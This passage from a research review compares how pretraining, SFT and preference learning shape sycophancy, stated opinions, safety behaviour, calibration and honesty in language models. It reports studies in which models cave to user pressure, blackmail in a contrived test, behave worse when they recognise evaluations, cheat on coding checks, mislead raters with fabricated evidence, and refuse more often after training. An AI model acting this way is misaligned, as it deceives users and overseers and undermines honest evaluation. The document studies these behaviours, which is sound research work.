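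| Checkpoint | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

Only the first column shows the doubling over Olmo 3's DPO stage, which an improved AlpacaEval score did not reveal. When the user named an answer, the SFT checkpoint already gave in nearly every time, so DPO had little room to make it worse. SycEval's objections always name an answer, which may be why Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage. The two papers draw opposite lessons about preference learning, but on both SycEval and this test, DPO made Olmo 3 give in more often and Tülu 3 less often.

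The distinction also helps explain the old disagreement over whether base models are sycophantic. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base model did. Studies will therefore tend to find sycophancy in base models if their prompts suggest an answer, and to trace it to post-training if they only express doubt.

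Yao and colleagues also separate how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 80% and the wrong one 10%, and another gives them 50% and 30%. In log-odds, the right option leads by 2.1 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds in both models by 1 towards the wrong option changes only the second model's answer, although it influenced both equally. Post-training usually makes models more confident, so they can change their answers less often while remaining just as suggestible.

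### Whose preferences?

Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of pretraining and SFT, and that preference learning plays a minor and inconsistent part. For these three recipes and benchmarks, the scores mostly support the claim about preference learning. The claim about pretraining and SFT is harder to assess because the base models often failed to produce a usable reply. On ELEPHANT, an LLM judge found only 15–48% of their replies coherent and relevant, so the jump in the ELEPHANT score at SFT partly reflects models learning to give advice at all. The table counts only the base models' coherent replies, which may not represent what the models would say if they could hold a conversation.

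All three models are also small, and each row follows a single training run. Each stage changes both the data and the method. The preference stage always comes after SFT, so a small change at the preference stage does not show what preference learning would have done to a model without SFT, or to one whose SFT data contained no flattery.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed. They used this difference as a "sycophancy direction" and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. SFT data and preference data scored about the same per example on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were also SFT datasets.

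That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the top datasets for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are mostly mathematics and programming exercises. A typical item is a word problem about a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report, which has no obvious connection to flattery. Strengthening the direction inside Olmo 3 also barely changed how sycophantic a judge found its answers, though it had a clear effect on the other two models.

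The comparison of volumes also leaves out how the methods differ. SFT's effect depends on how sycophantic the examples are, while DPO's depends on the difference between the two answers in a pair. In all three families, the chosen answers scored slightly higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, and DPO pushes the model in that direction on average over more than a hundred thousand pairs. Olmo 3's developers had already found that a model could learn something from the contrast between paired answers that it could not learn by imitating the same good answers.

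A larger problem is that preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data. If Olmo 3 copied a habit of validating users from GPT-4.1's answers, the habit would appear at the SFT stage even if it came from GPT-4.1's raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a first check, they scored pairs of human replies from Reddit, which activated the sycophancy direction less than the training data did. But human and model prose differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence of where GPT-4.1 got its habits. A better test would be to run the same SFT stage twice, once with answers from people and once with answers from a preference-trained model.

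The preference data did not come from human raters either. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model choose between answers from a pool of models. About half of Olmo 3's pairs came from a similar procedure, and nearly all the rest paired a large model's answer, assumed to be better, with a tiny model's. SmolLM3's preference data consist of two versions of Tülu 3's. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. They are evidence that the preference stage of these recipes is not the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out human preferences as the source. Those preferences may have entered through the SFT data and played little direct part in the stage that Yang and colleagues tested.

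### Sycophancy from neutral answers

It is unclear why DPO made Olmo 3 give in to bare objections far more often, since the preference data contained no examples of giving in. Only 4% of the pairs involve multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 11% of the time. The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which the preferences themselves reward agreement, does not seem to explain the increase.

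Blank and colleagues looked instead at the models that wrote the answers. The pairs made without a judge came mostly from Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, with the larger model's answers preferred. On their test with no answer named, the larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. When the researchers repeated Olmo 3's DPO stage with only these pairs, Olmo 3's rate rose from 12.5% to 38%, well above that of either Qwen model. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. However, the resulting model was also worse at the questions in general, so swapping the labels is not a practical fix.

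The DPO formula suggests how a student can show a behaviour more often than either of its teachers. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Behaviour that the first model shows 13.6% of the time and the second 0.6% of the time has a ratio of more than 20, so it gets a high reward even though neither model does it often. This is only a rough account, because the training data contain almost no conversations in which the behaviour could occur. As with subliminal learning, the student has to pick up the tendency from answers about other things.

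To test the idea, they trained 15 student models with different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models within a family were usually more sycophantic, so teacher size could in principle explain this result. OLMo 2 allows a check because its 7-billion-parameter model gave in more often than its 32-billion-parameter one. Training a student to prefer the smaller model's answers raised its rate to 17.9%, while training it to prefer the larger model's left the rate at 11.9%, about where it started.

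Differences in the teachers' sycophancy explain the results for other pairs less well. Qwen3 14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet training the student to prefer the 14B model's answers still doubled the student's sycophancy rate, to 24.5%. The two smallest Llama models were almost equally sycophantic, yet training the student to prefer the larger one's answers raised the rate to 21.9%. Something else must contribute, perhaps the difference in quality between the teachers' answers.

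The effect is spread thinly over the data, so a developer who read through the pairs looking for flattery would find nothing to delete. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce it. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models raised the rate only to 14.3%, while 75,000 were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint.

Blank and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of imitation and preference learning on this behaviour. Starting from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint and the full set of preference prompts, they trained one model by SFT on the chosen answers alone. Its rate of giving in rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, while DPO on both the chosen and rejected answers raised it to 31.6%. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers produced rates between 32% and 45%, although two of those models often failed to give a readable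 answer. The training method therefore made a difference when the starting model, prompts and preferred answers were held fixed, although the learning rate was five times higher for SFT than for DPO, which complicates the comparison. Imitation alone still produced nearly half the increase seen with DPO.

### Reading the method from the score

You can't tell how a model was trained from its sycophancy score. The best demonstration uses Tülu 3, whose official version gives in to bare objections 7% of the time after DPO. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage from the same SFT checkpoint and with the same prompts, but with answers from the two Qwen models, and got 27%. Both versions of Tülu 3 went through SFT and then DPO. The Olmo 3 model trained to imitate only the chosen answers gives in 21% of the time, so a tester who took a high rate as a sign of preference learning would judge it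 more likely to be preference-trained than the official Tülu 3.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger survey, supports the same conclusion. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open model lineages. They showed each model a short moral story, wrote its first verdict for it, and measured how much more often it abandoned that verdict after an objection than after a neutral remark. This difference typically changed by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the final one, in either direction. Olmo 3's Instruct and Think versions share a base model and went through the same sequence of methods, yet post-training made Instruct less likely to give in and Think more likely.

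The training data often mattered more than the stage. In Olmo 3, the effect of a contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps during the last part of pretraining, when the developers added text containing instructions and answers. In Apertus, another open model, the effect stayed low until SFT. Base models are therefore not a fixed point of comparison, since some have already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

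The questions on which a model gives in to pressure are more informative about its training than how often it gives in. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for each released model from related checkpoints, after allowing for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, predicting from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with the same average score can therefore give in on quite different questions, depending on their training history.

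A tester could use this pattern to link a model to a known relative, but not to identify the training method, because the routes also differ in their data. Five versions of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT, and their weak spots resembled the base model's much more closely than was usual for models that had been through SFT. If this holds in other model families, a close resemblance to the base model might suggest that the developer skipped SFT, though the tester would need access to the base model to see it.

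## Values and safety behaviour before and after preference learning

Two research groups have also compared checkpoints before and after preference learning on behaviour other than sycophancy. One studied the opinions models express on contested questions, and the other studied safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Both concluded that SFT determines most of this behaviour and that later stages change it little.

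### Opinions on contested questions

Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 base models with 4 and 8 billion through training. For SFT they used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of about 47,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. They then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO. Unlike DPO, SimPO uses no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers and trains the model until the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin.

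The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. These probabilities were then averaged for each topic, giving, for instance, 0.3 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition.

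Two measures describe how these numbers change:

- Drift magnitude is the change in one of the numbers between the start and end of a training stage.
- Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the number comes close to its highest or lowest value, where "close" means within the 95% confidence interval.

If the neutral share rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over 1,000 steps and is near its peak after 200, the drift magnitude is 0.3 and the drift time is 0.2.

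When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of SFT. With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15. The models learned these leanings from their data, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. "Neutral" is slightly misleading, because in a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced answers, so the model probably learned in large part to avoid the question.

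Scores on benchmarks of general ability, such as the exam-style test MMLU, did not decline during SFT. A developer could not have told from these scores that the model's stated opinions had changed.

### How small is "minimal"?

The preference stage used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular public datasets, with about 61,000 pairs from each. Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no value drift" at this stage. The table gives their published drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback, which appear to be for the small Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

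| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, neutral | DPO, support | DPO, neutral | SimPO, support | SimPO, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes some of these changes but not the largest. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, more than the 0.15 that the paper gives as an example of the effect of SFT on Alpaca. If the table does describe the WildChat model, SimPO also reversed nearly half of the 0.38 shift towards neutrality that SFT had produced.

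All three algorithms made the model less neutral on all three topics, which would be unlikely if the changes were random. Overall, SFT caused the largest single change, and preference learning then partly reversed it.

### What the pairs have to differ in

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small size of most changes to a low "value gap", which is the distance between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. They found that this distance was very small for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

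According to the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy, preference learning does not change a model's opinions if raters choose answers for their layout and never for their stance. Supportive and neutral answers then earn the same rewards on average.

However, a preference for one style of answer can also favour a stance. UltraFeedback's scores depend partly on helpfulness, and refusals are rarely helpful, so a model trained on it may well refuse less. When a model that used to refuse starts to answer, it will sometimes take a side, which could explain why neutrality fell everywhere in the table. The distance measure would also miss a weak but consistent lean, because it records how far apart two stances are, not which one the raters preferred. Similarly, Olmo 3's preference pairs contained almost no visible sycophancy but had a large effect on the model.

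To test the effect of a wide gap, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other, the labels were swapped. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance on immigration rose in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

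| SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

Preference learning can change a model's opinions a great deal, and how much depends on the algorithm, even when the base model, SFT data and preference pairs are the same. In the first row, one of PPO and DPO hardly changes the model's opinions, while the other moves them by half the scale.

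The paper's account of what each algorithm does is less convincing. It describes PPO as largely preserving what the model learned in SFT, because the KL penalty holds it near the SFT model. That fits the WildChat rows but not the last one, where PPO moved the model further than DPO did. The same is true of 8 of the 11 topics when the model started from Alpaca and the preferred answers opposed the value. The size of the KL penalty was the same in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation. (The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen, probably a copying slip, so the Alpaca figures may belong to the other model.)

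Qwen 3 4B fits quite well with the expectation that DPO amplifies opinions a model already leans towards and shifts it only partway towards others. After SFT on WildChat, DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 0.56 when the data favoured support, but raised its opposition by only 0.16 when the data favoured opposition. On abortion, however, DPO took the Llama model from almost always neutral to almost always opposed, raising opposition by 0.90.

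The training settings complicate the comparison further. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was twenty times that of PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues varied the KL penalty, DPO's β and SimPO's margin, and found that the margin made little difference. But the learning rate may account for some of the effects they attribute to the algorithms. They also report that a larger β let DPO move the model further, the opposite of what the exact solution predicts.

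### Gemini without its later stages

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal post from June 2026, describes a simpler comparison on far larger models. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only SFT, using Gemini's own mixture of examples. They compared the results with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests included:

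- Dilemmas in which one option is misaligned, adapted from the auditing tool Petri. An LLM judge recorded how often the model chose wrongly and how often it seemed aware of being tested.
- Harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful, to measure unsafe answers and needless refusals.
- A programming task in which the model had to optimise its solution against a timing script that it could not edit. The judge recorded how often the model cheated.
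- 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with judges looking for particular behaviours in the model's reasoning and answers.

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests, although the team had expected reinforcement learning to matter more. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The result on cheating is perhaps the most surprising, because reinforcement learning with automatic checks can reward a model for fooling the checker.

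The finding resembles the sycophancy results for three small open models, whose scores were also mostly in place after SFT. It is valuable because such comparisons seldom include production models, and outsiders can't run them on those models. But the post reports only the combined effect of all the stages after SFT. Even if those stages produced no net change, readers could not tell whether preference learning had no effect or RLVR cancelled its effect.

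Similar scores also don't prove equal behaviour. To show that, the team would need to say in advance how large a difference would matter. The error bars are 95% confidence intervals on the tests, so they don't show how much a second training run would have differed. The team also warns that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms, which can hide a real difference. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of answers, for example, a bad behaviour that doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% would appear as a rise from about 2.2% to 2.4%.

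### What readers objected to

One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. If so, removing that stage would change little, even if a better version would have had a larger effect. The post's results can't show whether this is true, and its claim explicitly excludes other model families and future versions of Gemini. The same comparison on another developer's models could give a different result.

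The same reader thought that the Petri-style tests might miss whatever reinforcement learning does change. A dilemma in a single prompt can't show how a model behaves fifty steps into a task, and it may be easy to recognise as a test. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they recognised an evaluation, apparently because they took it for a test of strategic skill. The user prompts partly meet this objection because they come from ordinary use, but few of them probably give a model a chance for serious misconduct.

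Other readers asked what counted as SFT. One asked whether the data and settings were exactly those used at the start of production training. Another asked whether SFT included training on the outputs of a model given special instructions. The second question matters most for comparing imitation with preference learning, because if a model already trained with reinforcement learning wrote the example answers, an "SFT-only" Gemini may have learned the effects of reinforcement learning by imitation.

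The post includes no results for the pretrained models alone, so it also leaves open how much of the similarity comes from pretraining rather than SFT. A follow-up provides some evidence on this and on the source of the example answers.

### Traits inherited from a teacher

If SFT causes a bad habit, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly badly, and investigates three traits of SFT-only Gemini:

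- Negative emotion, which the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of 800 documents dated from that year.
- Blackmail, in a highly contrived scenario.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

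Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the training answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the other sources. The base model and prompts were the same each time, so these traits must have come largely from the teacher's answers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. Olmo's base model also showed less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data, which suggests that pretraining contributes too.

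The team then looked for the examples responsible. About 7% of the prompts produced an answer that mentioned a date, and about 5% produced role-play. The student still became confused about dates when it was trained on Gemini's answers to the date prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest, but not when the two sources were swapped. Swapping the answers to the role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail, perhaps because Gemini's willingness to play a part leads it to act out the scenario.

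Yet dropping those prompts had almost no effect, and a model trained on Gemini's other answers still acquired the trait. One explanation is that replacing an answer shows the model a different way to behave, whereas deleting it leaves the model to behave in whatever way best fits the remaining answers. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts, all of which Gemini or Olmo's teacher had refused, was enough to increase it.

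Subliminal learning, at least in its strict form, is an unlikely explanation because the teacher and student had different initial weights. The transfer was also uneven. Students were less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail.

In the Gemini comparison, a habit from one generation's reinforcement learning could therefore reach the next generation through the example answers used in SFT. Removing the new model's own reinforcement learning would then leave the habit unchanged, and the habit would appear to come from SFT. Google DeepMind concludes that once a teacher model has a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, the behaviour is easier to pass on.

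The follow-up shows that SFT on example answers from an already trained model can pass on some of that model's traits, even when the prompts are ordinary ones from another developer's data. It does not show that this is what happened with Gemini. Nobody has traced date confusion or blackmail to reinforcement learning in an earlier model, and both could equally have begun in pretraining or in an older set of example answers.

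### Differences that begin before SFT

If models can pick up habits from example answers, they might also pick them up earlier, from the text used to train the base model. Many developers end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses a smaller amount of higher-quality text. Researchers can add documents during midtraining or earlier, give all the models the same later training, and test whether the resulting differences in behaviour survive.

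*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary text and one on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots. AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers based most of the synthetic documents' scenarios on one group of questions and kept a second group, from a textbook, out of the training data.

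| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, both from Olmo 3's recipe. On the questions with matching documents, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. A tester who saw only these scores might think one model had better preference training, even though their post-training was identical.

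Post-training partly changed the order of the models. Afterwards, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to many examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Base-model scores therefore do not reliably predict even which of two models will do better after identical post-training.

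OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same idea on a model similar to its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. They did about equally well on a science test and programming problems, so ordinary benchmarks would not have told them apart.

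On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On five of seven chat tests, the model that had read about good AI behaviour and the one that had read about bad AI behaviour scored about the same. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on all seven tests, one of which was built from real ChatGPT conversations likely to provoke deception. This suggests that reading about AI alignment at all mattered more than whether the AI in the documents behaved well. When the models acted as agents, with opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

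The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. Tice and colleagues tested their models mainly on questions close to the added documents, which is also where OpenAI found lasting differences. Their models were also trained on about 16 times as much synthetic text as OpenAI's. OpenAI's pipeline contained no preference learning, so its results can't show whether preference learning removes differences that arise in midtraining. Tice and colleagues found that DPO did not remove these differences on the multiple-choice test.

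Later training may also bring out differences that midtraining leaves hidden. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of aligned behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. OpenAI's later training consisted of mathematics, code and reasoning, so the models had little occasion to apply anything they had learned about good conduct.

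Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash in a similar way, first on documents stating that Gemini has certain traits and then on chats in which it displays them. The team found that the chats instilled the traits effectively, even on inputs unlike those in training. The chats are SFT data, so a model can acquire robust traits of this kind by imitation, without preference data.

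## Honesty, calibration and resistance to pressure

If a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have learned the wrong answer in pretraining, or it may answer Canberra when asked neutrally and have switched to Sydney because this user insisted. The reply is inaccurate in both cases but dishonest only in the second.

### Belief, truth and confidence

Honesty means saying what one believes, even if the belief is false, so it differs from accuracy. Whether language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense is debatable, so researchers often treat a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, compares those answers with the ones the model gives when it has some reason to lie. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is inaccurate but passes this kind of test, while one that answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally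 and "Sydney" under pressure fails it.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 90% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the rest. If 45 of the first 50 answers and 30 of the second 50 are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. If only 35 of the first 50 are right, it is overconfident on those by 20 percentage points, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 10 points. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that guesses on a four-option test and gives each option a probability of 25% has no calibration error.

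A tester can ask the model to state its confidence, or sample its answers repeatedly to find the probability it gives to each one. The two measures may differ.

### Why rewards can spoil calibration

The best-known measurement of calibration is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report from 2023. On part of MMLU, the base model's probabilities for the answer options closely matched how often those options were correct, with a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training with PPO, the error was 0.074, or about seven percentage points.

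We can expect a model rewarded for right answers to become overconfident. Suppose the more plausible of two answers is right 70% of the time, and let p be the probability that the model gives to that answer. A model trained to predict the right answer has the lowest loss at p = 0.7, just as an SFT student does best by matching its teacher's proportions, so it ends up calibrated. If training instead gives the model one point for each right answer, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The model then scores best by always giving the more plausible answer, even though that answer is wrong 30% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With β = 0.2 and a reference model that starts at p = 0.7, the optimal p is about 0.95.

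This argument holds even if no rater prefers confident answers, since a program could award the points. Overconfident answer probabilities therefore can't distinguish preference learning from RLVR, and SFT on the overconfident model's answers would reproduce the overconfidence. The GPT-4 comparison can't separate the methods either, because it shows the model only before and after post-training, which included both SFT and RLHF. It also covers only one model, now more than three years old.

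Reinforcement learning can also teach good calibration if the reward depends on confidence. Suppose the model states a confidence c and receives a penalty of (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is lowest at c = 0.7. The effect on calibration depends on what the reward measures, and human raters can only reward what looks right to them.

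### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters can't easily check an answer. In the first of two tasks, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on example answers and arguments, then trained it with PPO. They tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments on this kind of task and the other to Chatbot Arena votes.

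The second task was programming. The researchers started with a model trained on correct programs and used PPO to reward it for passing each problem's two simplest tests, out of 34 on average. They chose this reward because their raters usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written each answer. They had up to three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. In the table, the error rate is the share of all judgements that were wrong. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong.

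| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

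An ordinary approval score would have counted this as progress. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after RLHF. If raters approve 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones before, and 40 right and 30 wrong after, approval rises from 60% to 70%, but the whole increase comes from mistakes that raters failed to notice. Detecting this requires comparing the approvals with an answer key, as Wen and colleagues did. That comparison isn't possible with a chat benchmark based on votes.

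The raters' comments suggest how this happened. On the reading task, the trained model picked out favourable evidence or made it up, and its arguments for wrong answers were more coherent. The trained programming model made fewer of the common errors people look for, and its programs were harder to read. Some programs passed every test the rater wrote but failed the full set of tests.

Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so a rater with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The result may not apply to raters who can check an answer properly. Wen and colleagues also report that raters became more confident in their mistaken approvals, but the programming bonuses encouraged overconfidence. A fully confident rater earned $9 for a correct judgement and $1 for a wrong one, while an unsure rater earned $2, so even a rater who was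 guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain. The researchers advise against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

The experiment compares an SFT model with the same model after reinforcement learning and finds a difference that approval scores miss. But only the reading task involved preference learning, because the programming reward came from automatic tests. The researchers also didn't compare against a model given more SFT instead of PPO, so some of the change might come from further training of any kind. The experiment also doesn't show dishonesty in the strict sense. A model that argues well for a wrong answer may be giving the answer it would give to anyone, and the researchers didn't test whether it would answer differently under neutral questioning.

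*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Any test that checks an answer one fact at a time can miss paltering, because each statement may be true.

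### Rewarding honesty directly

If raters reward the appearance of accuracy, a developer could try to reward honesty itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report such an attempt at OpenAI. They generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and willingness to express uncertainty, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier really exists, and to answer well the model must plainly retract the claim.

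Two models started from the same point and had the same amount of reinforcement learning. One trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks, while the other trained on that mixture with 5% replaced by the new conversations. On other conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.406 and the second scored 0.607.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the models on 53 tests that they had not used in training, including MASK and tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut that the developers did not intend). The model with trait training did better than the standard model on 44 of them, and its average score over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. In another experiment, a model whose added conversations were all about health still did better than the standard model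 on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the standard model.

The trained model may have scored higher because it had become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real ChatGPT traffic, and the model improved on 14 of these, which makes that explanation less likely. But the average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may give a model fewer chances to misbehave, or the model may have gained more on the other tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

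The trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests even when counting only questions that both models answered, so its higher refusal rate does not seem to fully explain its better results. It refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%.

They also tried to steer the models towards bad behaviour by starting each conversation with an instruction to play a particular character. The scores below are averages over five tests on health and mental health.

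| Character in the instruction | Standard training | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives improper mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad characters damaged the model with trait training much less than the other model, while the good one helped both about equally. So the trait-trained model had not simply learned to ignore such instructions.

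Resistance to later training is harder to interpret. After SFT-style training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's scores on three broader alignment tests fell by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for a model with no prior reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

### What the missing SFT model would have shown

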